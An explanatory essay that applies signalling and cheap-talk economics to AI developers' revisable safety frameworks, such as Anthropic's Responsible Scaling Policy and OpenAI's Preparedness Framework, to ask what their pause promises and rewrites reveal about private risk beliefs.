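# What revisable safety commitments reveal about an AI developer's private beliefs about risk

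## What AI developers promise, and how outsiders can learn from a promise

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known as safety frameworks, on the dangers those models may pose. In each framework, the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it promises to do if it finds them, from tightening security to stopping work on a model. Companies began making these promises voluntarily, and a company can usually rewrite its own framework.

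Governments, customers and job applicants read these frameworks partly for clues to how dangerous the developer itself thinks its models are. The developer has what economists call private information, such as unreleased models, test results and internal incident reports that outsiders mostly have not seen. The most important piece here is its private risk belief, the probability of serious harm that it assigns to its own models. People in a company can disagree about that probability, so the term refers to the estimate its leaders act on. Outsiders cannot look up this estimate, but they can see which promises a developer makes, how binding those promises are, what it later rewrites and what it does when a promise becomes burdensome to keep.

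### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defined the term in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if the protections are not ready. The finding that activates the commitment is called the trigger.

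Karnofsky gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. It applies to a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of catastrophic power. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run and retrain the model, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot provide these protections should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

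Finding out whether a model has reached the trigger is difficult. The ideal experiment would ask novices with time, money, basic equipment and the model to build and release the weapon. It would then compare them with a group working without the model, but nobody can run such an experiment. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert stand in for a future model over chat to learn where people get stuck. Mostly, they ask the model biology and chemistry questions. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the real task, so a model that does badly is probably far from the trigger, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Developers can allow for this by acting when the tests suggest that the trigger is near.

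OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes such a promise. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI promises to keep the model off the market until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These may include training the model to refuse, monitoring and banning users, and limiting access to people the company trusts. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole process without a person. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to halt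 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Much of this depends on judgement. The advisory group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a test score alone, and "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. A developer can therefore weaken a promise without changing its text, by deciding that the trigger has not been reached or that the protections are good enough. Frameworks also differ in how firmly they link protections to thresholds. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic specified which protections each threshold required, while Google DeepMind left this to be decided case by case.

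### From the first frameworks to Seoul

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by autumn 2024.

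In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain any changes publicly.

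Four more companies joined later. By METR's count in December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include terms for their own revision.

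California's Senate Bill 53 has since added legal weight to these promises, which began as voluntary. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though the developer still writes the text.

### Who may change a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, explains in a few lines how it can be amended. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences from the old one.

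Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy without the agreement of any regulator, customer or rival, and the public may learn of a change on the day it takes effect. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto amendments, although the policy lets it veto the choice of who reviews the company's risk reports. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year.

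OpenAI's procedure is similar. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, so it planned to revisit its strictest promise, to halt development, before that promise could apply. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way after the company's Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

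Promises like these are revisable commitments, which their author may change or drop without anyone else's consent. A commitment is binding if its author would lose something significant by breaking or rewriting it, whether because of law, contract, reputation or money already spent. The same document can look revisable to one reader and binding to another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. On the day of the change, Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

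Even a small revision can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) gives its reasons for each change in its public list of versions. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A company could make that change because it wanted better tests or because it wanted fewer of them.

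### What a signature reveals

Economists analyze cases like this by sorting people or firms into types according to what each privately knows or believes. Suppose a developer is either worried, meaning it privately thinks the danger is high, or unworried, meaning it thinks the danger is low. Real beliefs lie along a range, but two types are enough to show the logic. The types are pooling if they act alike, so that an observer learns nothing about type from the act, and separating if they act differently, so that the act reveals the type. Most acts fall in between, with one type more likely to perform them than the other. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise their estimate of the developer's type.

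In an invented example, half of all developers are worried, and a safety pledge is signed by 90% of the worried developers and 60% of the unworried. Out of 100 developers, 45 worried and 30 unworried ones sign. Signing gives the unworried a reputation for being careful. And, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, people who think a dangerous capability is far off may expect an if-then commitment to require little of them beyond the testing.

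| | Sign | Refuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Unworried | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Share who are worried | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Before the pledge, an outsider would put the chance that any given developer is worried at 50%. If the developer signs, the chance is 45 out of 75, or 60%. If it refuses, the chance is 5 out of 25, or 20%. Written as Bayes' rule, the calculation for a signature is:

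P(worried | signs) = P(signs | worried) × P(worried) ÷ P(signs) = 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

Signing raises an outsider's estimate that a developer is worried by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, while refusing lowers it by 30 points, to 20%. Most developers sign whether or not they are worried, but refusal is four times as common among the unworried (40%) as among the worried (10%). The estimate must stay at 50% on average, and because three in four developers sign, the rise after a signature must be a third the size of the fall after a refusal. An act that nearly every developer performs therefore cannot be strong evidence that a developer is worried.

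The result depends on the assumption that 90% of worried developers and 60% of unworried ones sign, and nobody has measured the real rates. If 85% of unworried developers sign, a signature raises the outsider's estimate that a developer is worried only from 50% to 51%, and a refusal lowers it only to 40%. The result also depends on the starting estimate: if it is 10%, a signature raises it only to 14%, even at the original rates.

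Several signatures may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If an outsider treats the Seoul pledge and a later framework as two independent signals, each with the 90% and 60% from the example, the estimate rises to 69%. But a company that promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and then published one, has mostly shown that it publishes the documents it promises. Refusals need similar care. The six Seoul signatories missing from METR's list may be unworried, short of staff, or building nothing close to the thresholds. Silence is comparable to a refusal only when the company faced the same choice as those that signed.

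### Belief, concern and conduct

The word "worried" can also conflate three things an outsider may want to know: how likely the developer thinks harm is, how much it cares about that harm, and what it will do. Caring here means being willing to give up profit or a lead over rivals to avoid a given chance of disaster. A developer that puts the chance at 1% and cares a great deal may hold back a model that a less concerned developer would release despite putting the chance at 10%.

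Which of these an outsider needs to know depends on their purpose. A regulator deciding whether to step in may need only a good forecast of what the developer will do. Someone who wants to use the developer's inside knowledge as evidence of how dangerous AI is needs to separate the developer's belief about risk from the rest.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sentence combines a belief about AI with a forecast of the company's conduct, and a reader can take the belief as sincere and still doubt the forecast. That same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This action is consistent with either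 a high estimate of the danger or a modest estimate combined with a great deal of concern.

There are three competing views about what outsiders can infer about a developer's beliefs from its promises. Sceptics hold that a promise the developer can rewrite reveals almost nothing, because unworried developers will sign it about as readily as worried ones. Others, drawing on the economics of signalling, argue that burdensome, binding promises do separate developers by belief, because only the worried ones will find the constraint worth accepting. The third view is that a developer keeps its discretion because it is uncertain about the right rule and fears less careful competitors, so outsiders are wrong to take its refusal to bind itself as a sign of low concern.

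## The view that a promise its author can rewrite reveals almost nothing

When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, Karnofsky defended the change on the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that the promise had never bound the company, because its leaders could amend the policy and would do so whenever they disagreed with what it required. On this view, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders wanted to, even though that condition was unwritten.

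Habryka's argument about conduct also applies to belief. If a developer will pause only when its leaders want to, an unworried developer gives up nothing by promising to pause, because it does not expect to want to. It can publish the same text as a worried developer and rewrite it if the conditions for a pause are ever met. Until then it gets the same credibility reward, meaning whatever a developer gains when others think it careful, such as customers, recruits or lighter regulation. Both types of developer therefore make the same promise, so the promise reveals nothing about what either believes.

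### Did Anthropic present its policy as binding?

Habryka recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had himself bound to resist the Sirens. Some also said that they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, also defended the policy publicly in 2023. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints his comments.

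After the 2026 change, Hubinger replied that he had defended the clarity of the text and had never said it would stay the same. He also accepted that people should now expect less from such policies, because they were supposed to lead to regulation, which had become very unlikely. Karnofsky, whom Habryka exempted from the complaint, thought there was probably some truth in it. But he was surprised at how few people could say who had promised what, and he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

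Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gives the most useful testimony, which Zvi quotes at length. Thomas conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now held. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said there was no secret internal version that spelled out what a "commitment" meant or what would follow from breaking one. If that is right, the company itself had not settled how firmly it was bound, and outsiders were not simply missing a fact that insiders knew.

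An employee's assurance that a policy is binding is also just a statement, and an easy one to make. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability was near zero. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models later that year, after it had dropped the unconditional promise. This decision fits Habryka's account of what makes a company pause. It also shows that leaders who are free to decide sometimes choose to hold back.

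### A model of costless messages

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds its sender to nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can reveal when the sender and the receiver want different things. With a developer as the sender and a regulator as the receiver, their model runs as follows:

1. Chance sets the level of risk, a number from 0 to 1. The developer learns it and the regulator does not.
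2. The developer sends a message.
3. The regulator revises its beliefs using Bayes' rule and chooses how tightly to restrict the developer.
4. Each side's payoff depends on the risk and the restriction. The wording of the message has no direct effect on either payoff.

In equilibrium, the developer sends the message that serves it best given how the regulator will interpret it, and the regulator interprets messages correctly given what developers send.

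*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that there is always what economists call a babbling equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the regulator ignores every message, so the developer has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well choose without regard to the risk. Since the messages are then unrelated to the risk, the regulator is right to ignore them.

Sometimes babbling is the only possibility. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) state that talk can be meaningful only if senders with different information want different responses. Job applicants don't meet this condition, because able and less able applicants all want the job. The sceptics' case is strongest when developers don't meet it either. This happens if every developer, however dangerous its models, wants the lightest regulation it can get, since all of them will then send whichever message produces it.

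Developers may instead want some restriction when the risk is high, but less than the regulator would choose. Suppose every level of risk is equally likely and the regulator wants a restriction equal to the risk. The developer wants a slightly lower restriction, and the difference, b, is called its bias. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the restriction it gets and the one it wants. Dean (2017) solves an equivalent version of this model in *Cheap Talk*.

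With a bias of 0.05, exact reports cannot work. If the regulator believed them, a developer with a risk of 0.50 would report 0.45. The regulator would learn to add 0.05, developers would subtract more, and the reports would no longer convey the risk. Broad categories can still work, because a developer that wants to understate its risk must report a whole category lower, which may bring a restriction further from the one it wants than an honest report would.

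The regulator responds to each message with the midpoint of its category. A developer exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or some developers near the boundary would switch. This requires each category to be narrower than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three categories whose widths add up to 1 must therefore be about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 wide, covering risks from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 1. At the first boundary, the developer wants a restriction of 0.48, which is equally far from the regulator's two responses, 0.27 and 0.70. Three categories is the maximum because a fourth would need a negative width.

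The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other biases. The last column shows how much the messages reduce the regulator's uncertainty, measured as the average fall in the variance of its estimate.

| Bias | Most messages the regulator can tell apart | Risks that fit the most reassuring message | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 81% |
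| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

In this model, reassuring messages are less precise than alarming ones. With a bias of 0.05, the most reassuring message is consistent with more than half of all possible risks, while the most alarming one is consistent with only the top 13%. A developer that wants to seem safe has little reason to exaggerate its danger, so an admission of great danger is informative. A statement that the risks are manageable could come from a developer with a risk of 0.05 or one with a risk of 0.50.

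The asymmetry depends on which way the developer wants to mislead. A company may also gain from sounding alarmed, because talk of danger advertises the power of its models and may make it look responsible. If that motive is stronger than the motive to reassure, the bias reverses and alarm becomes the vague message. A reader has to decide which motive dominates before applying the asymmetry, and the answer may differ between a statement to investors and one to a regulator.

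The table also shows how much the sceptical view depends on the size of the bias. A developer whose wishes differ only slightly from the regulator's can reveal most of what it knows through its statements, even if it faces no penalty for false ones. Nobody has measured the bias of any AI developer, and 0.05 is only an illustration. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist, but they repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

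### When listeners should believe a promise

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticises economists who dismiss all statements that have no direct effect on payoffs. People act on such statements, and a listener's mistake can hurt the speaker as well. In one example, a worker knows her own ability and an employer must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her description.

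They also think babbling is often implausible as a prediction, even though it is always an equilibrium. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives this some theoretical support. It assumes that a few senders are always honest and a few receivers are always credulous. If senders with higher values also send higher messages, and receivers respond to higher messages with higher actions, only the most informative equilibrium survives in the uniform case above, even as the shares of honest senders and credulous receivers approach zero.

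*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) describes experiments in which senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but consistently revealed more than it predicts. This is only mild evidence that frameworks are candid, because a company that drafts a framework with lawyers and weeks of review has more opportunity to be strategic than a volunteer in an experiment.

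Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements about what the speaker will do, such as promises. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If someone wants a friend to join her for dinner and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. She gains nothing by misleading him, and once he believes her, she has a reason to go there.

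The promise "We will pause if our model can do X" fails the first test because a developer with no intention of pausing would still like governments and recruits to believe it. Whether the promise passes the second test depends on how rivals would respond. If believing it led them to hold back as well, the developer would lose less by pausing and might prefer to keep its word. If they would use the pause to get ahead, their belief doesn't give the developer that reason to keep its word.

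Farrell and Rabin illustrate the more hopeful version with an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag will hunt stag too, so the announcement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains from making it, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. Aumann concluded that the announcement is worthless, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal. An if-then commitment may be in the same position. It could help developers who all prefer joint restraint to coordinate, yet reveal little about whether any one of them is worried.

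### If lying has a price

Sobel and Crawford's model assumes that the sender loses nothing by sending a false message. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a loss equal to k times the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. This loss may come from audits and penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. It raises the bias at which messages become uninformative from 0.25 to 0.25 plus k.

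Suppose the developer's bias is 0.3 and k is 0.25. Kartik's formulas then imply that developers with a risk above about 0.80 make claims from which the regulator can work out their exact risk, while all the others make the most reassuring claim available. A developer with a risk just above 0.80 claims about 0.23, and the regulator infers the true figure because it expects understatement. If the developer honestly reported 0.80, the regulator would take its risk to be about 0.98. Nearly all developers therefore understate their risk, even though doing so has a downside for them and doesn't mislead the regulator about those with a risk above about 0.80.

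Here too, messages at the reassuring end of the scale are hard to tell apart. A lying cost helps an outsider recognise the most dangerous cases but not distinguish among the rest. A developer whose language is unusually frank may also look worse than its competitors without being any more dangerous.

A revisable promise carries a revision cost, which is what the developer loses by rewriting the promise instead of keeping it. Unlike Kartik's lying cost, this loss occurs only if the developer rewrites the promise. A developer that thinks the trigger is unlikely to be met may expect never to incur it.

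### Embarrassment and who can cause it

In defending the change, Karnofsky answered the charge that frameworks are empty by arguing that the policies only needed to make it embarrassing for a company to fall short of a standard it had publicly tied to safety, and so did not have to be ironclad. He believes this worked in at least one case. Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy, because the target gave busy teams across the company a reason to cooperate. Staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard also heard the objection that they would have to explain it in the next public report.

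Rewriting the policy was also slow. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise its promises at any time. Anthropic revised the policy despite the difficulty, which suggests that its leaders expected keeping the old promise to be more burdensome than changing it. An outsider can read the earlier promise as evidence that Anthropic would accept some inconvenience for safety, and the rewrite as evidence that there was a limit to how much it would accept.

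Embarrassment can also make a developer less candid. Karnofsky worried that under the old policy the company would constantly have to argue that its models were below a threshold or that its protections were good enough, because admitting otherwise would have had drastic consequences. When revising a promise would be very damaging, a developer can therefore leave the text intact but report less reliably on risk.

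The size of the penalty for rewriting a promise depends on who would impose it. In a comment that Zvi reprints, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people concerned about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering harder rules. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the promises had also helped to attract investors. Critics, safety-minded recruits, governments and investors could each, in principle, penalize Anthropic for a rewrite.

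Employees are the best placed to respond to a change, because they hear of it early and can resign. According to Thomas, staff could follow discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. But Thomas thought the new version was better, though he felt something like grief for the old one, and his colleague Sam Bowman publicly defended the new one. Habryka said that the senior employees who had called the policy binding had since become very rich through the company. That gives them a reason to stay, but it doesn't show that their support was insincere.

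Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in attracting recruits, although he thought a widespread impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Those recruits had already joined by the time the company rewrote the promise. Future recruits can still stay away, but their alternative may be a developer that promised less. Customers hardly figured in the dispute, and a business that buys access to a model may even prefer a policy that makes delays less likely.

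According to Zvi, almost all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat from Anthropic's central safety promises. He argues that public anger was the enforcement mechanism all along. Karnofsky wants revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but hopes people will judge them on their merits rather than treat every loosening as bad in itself. That may be a sensible way to improve a policy, but it would also make the next promise easier to rewrite, and so weaker evidence of what its author believes.

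One reader of Zvi's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously. A developer known for caution has more to lose from rewriting a promise than one that nobody trusted, so a revisable promise from the cautious developer is somewhat better evidence of its beliefs about risk.

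## The view that costly, binding promises sort developers by belief

If a promise is better evidence of a developer's beliefs when the developer would lose more by rewriting it, a large enough loss might make it very good evidence. This argument relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that reveals something about its sender because a different type of sender would not benefit from copying it.

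### Why expense alone is not enough

The economist Michael Spence formalised the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how productive they will be. Suppose a degree raises a worker's career earnings by 100, and the effort of getting it is as bad as losing 60 for a productive worker and 140 for an unproductive one. Productive workers would gain 40 by studying and unproductive workers would lose 40, so only the productive ones study. Employers can then infer productivity from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

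The degree works as a signal because it costs the productive worker less than it would cost an imitator. If it cost everyone 60, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone 140, nobody would, so employers would learn nothing in either case. For the same reason, a company's heavy spending on safety shows that it is worried only if an unworried company would have found the spending less worthwhile.

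A pause in development can meet Spence's condition. Two developers may lose the same revenue by pausing, but the worried one also avoids a harm it takes seriously, so it loses less overall.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal between states. A state can sink costs by spending something it will never get back, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these definitions depend on when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. These two factors can vary independently, which gives four combinations, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair.

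| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender that breaks its word pays | Anthropic's former pledge to pause if it lacked adequate protections |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Anthropic's randomised trial to find out how much its models add to weapons risks |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | The risk reports that Anthropic has promised every three to six months |
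| Reducible costs | Now | A sender that keeps its word recovers some of the cost | Anthropic's early work on filters for weapons-related requests, which it would need anyway to keep its promises |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-running checks on how data centres use AI chips (instalment costs) and investments in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). It also counted the revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying its first Claude chatbot as an instalment cost.

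Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Quek notes that when a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Some instalments are easier to stop than others, and Quek observes that a sender that can stop may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes it will continue. Anthropic's risk reports are instalments that the company can stop. GovAI welcomed them as a gain in transparency, but Anthropic could drop the promise of future reports by revising its policy again.

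### A model of a promise to pause

Suppose a developer can publicly promise that on a fixed date it will pause work on more capable models. This promise is certain to come due, unlike a promise to pause only if a particular event occurs. The numbers below are invented and all use the same unit.

1. The developer signs or refuses. Signing brings a credibility reward of 12, which it collects before the date arrives. Refusing brings nothing.
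2. On the date, a pause costs the developer some amount in lost revenue and lost ground.
3. The pause also averts harm, which a worried developer values at 30 and an unworried one at 2.

The first case is a promise that the developer has to keep. The worried developer gains 12 + 30 from signing, minus the cost of the pause, so it signs if the pause costs less than 42. The unworried developer gains 12 + 2 minus the same cost, so it signs only if the pause costs less than 14. If the pause costs between 14 and 42, only the worried developer signs. At a cost of 20, for example, the worried developer gains 22 by signing and the unworried one would lose 6. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that the developer was worried can then be certain from whether it signs.

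Outside that range, even a binding promise reveals nothing about a developer's beliefs. If the pause costs 10, both types sign and pause, because the cost is too low to deter even the unworried developer. If it costs 50, both refuse, because the cost is high enough to deter the worried one too.

Now let the developer rewrite the promise when the date arrives, at some revision cost. It will choose whichever is cheaper, pausing or rewriting. With the pause at 20, the payoffs are:

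| | Refuse | Sign and pause | Sign and rewrite (revision cost 3) | Sign and rewrite (revision cost 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 10 | 22 | 9 | −3 |
| Unworried | 0 | −6 | 9 | −3 |

The worried developer gets 10 even if it refuses to sign, because it would pause anyway. At a revision cost of 3, the unworried developer signs, collects 12, rewrites the promise and keeps 9. To deter it from signing, pausing and revising must each cost it more than the reward. The pause must cost more than 14, as before, and the revision must cost more than 12.

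Stricter wording doesn't help. If the promise required a pause costing 1,000, both types would still sign at a revision cost of 3, and both would later rewrite it. In this model, then, the cost of rewriting a promise limits what the promise can reveal. Conduct after signing can still distinguish the two types. If the pause costs 20 and revision costs 3, both types sign but only the worried one pauses.

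### When readers discount a weak promise

The fixed reward of 12 is unrealistic because outsiders should give less credit for signing a promise they know is easy to rewrite. Suppose instead that the reward is 12 only when outsiders are sure that the signatory is worried, and shrinks in proportion to their doubt. Half of all developers are worried, as before, and the pause costs 20.

If everyone signs, outsiders remain at 50% and the reward is 6. Unworried developers are happy to sign at any revision cost below that. Between 6 and 12, some of them drop out. As they do, a signature becomes better evidence and the reward rises, until signing and later rewriting leaves an unworried developer no better off than refusing. At that point the reward equals the revision cost, which gives a simple rule:

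P(worried | signs) = revision cost ÷ 12

A developer that signs a promise with a revision cost of 8 is 67% likely to be worried, and the likelihood rises to 75% when the cost is 9. Signing a promise that is moderately costly to revise is therefore partial evidence that a developer is worried.

### Adding a price for signing

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, studied a similar problem among states. A state decides whether to join an institution, a partner decides whether to cooperate with it, and the state then either cooperates in return or cheats. In a version with invented numbers, cooperation is worth 8 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one, while cheating is worth 6 to either, a gain of 10 minus a penalty of 4. The reliable state therefore cooperates and the unreliable one cheats. If joining is free, both join and the partner can't tell them apart. With an entry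 fee of 7, only the reliable state joins, because it still comes out ahead by 1 while the unreliable one would lose 1. If the fee is above 8, even reliable states stay out.

An entry fee can also separate the two types of developer in the pause model, but only if it falls within a certain range. With the original reward of 12, a pause cost of 20 and a revision cost of 3, a fee between 9 and 12 deters the unworried developer but not the worried one, because only the unworried developer would also have to pay for a later revision. The width of this range equals the revision cost. If revision were free, signing would be worth the same to both types, so no fee would separate them.

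Martin also describes a real case in which signing did sort the signatories. Jana von Stein studied the article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty that commits states to avoid certain currency restrictions. She found that the states that signed were those that would find compliance easy, and that signing did little to constrain them further. This supports the idea that commitments sort those who make them, but they may sort by ease of compliance rather than by belief. A developer might find it easy to commit to a pause because it has little revenue to lose or because its next model is late, and not because it is worried about risk.

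### What happens when refusing is dangerous

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a less hopeful result with the same four kinds of signal. They ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival cannot tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack before the United States gains an overwhelming advantage. If the rival does not attack, the United States decides whether to use that advantage.

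Signals with sunk or instalment costs never separate the types in this model. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early attack, because it hopes to dominate later, so it will send any such signal that a restrained state would. Tying hands can make the rival safe without revealing which type it faces. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, both types make the promise and keep it. The types separate only under special assumptions, including that an aggressive state would rather be attacked than leave its advantage unused.

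The result differs in the pause model because an unworried developer can refuse without penalty. Suppose regulators and customers impose a penalty of 10 on a developer that refuses. Signing is now worth 22 more than refusing, before the cost of the pause, and the range of pause costs that separates the types moves up to between 24 and 52. At a pause cost of 20, both types sign and keep a promise that only the worried type would have accepted before. Pressure to sign may make developers safer, but it makes their signatures less informative. California's Senate Bill 53 is an extreme case because it requires large developers to publish a framework, so publication alone reveals nothing about their beliefs.

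### How large are the reward and the revision cost?

For a real company, the reward and the revision cost can only be guessed. Critics of Anthropic tend to think the reward is considerable. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses the company of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If she is right, the revision cost would also have to be considerable for the old pledge to distinguish a company worried about risk from one that wanted the marketing.

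The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments in February 2026 gives some idea of what a developer loses by revising them. According to Zvi, some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make only those safety efforts that don't interfere much with its business plans. The loss of trust was real, but part of it fell on other developers, and a company deciding whether to rewrite its commitments has no commercial reason to count the harm to its rivals.

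In the model, the developer collects the reward before the pause falls due, as a company does when it has already hired recruits and taken investment. If outsiders withheld the reward until a developer had paused, an unworried developer would gain nothing by signing and then rewriting. A deposit would have a similar effect. Patell and Guest propose that a state could place money or AI chips with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. In the pause model, a forfeitable deposit of 10 would raise the total cost of rewriting from 3 to 13, just enough to separate the types.

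### Future gains and changing minds

Patell and Guest raise two problems that apply to developers as well as to states. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial compared with what powerful AI offers later. In the pause model, a revision cost of 15 separates worried developers from unworried ones when everyone expects the pause to cost 20. Suppose more capable models have raised the cost of pausing to 100 by the time the pause is due. The worried developer would then lose a net 70 by pausing but only 15 by rewriting its commitment, so it would rewrite. An outsider would be wrong to take the rewrite as proof that the developer had never been worried.

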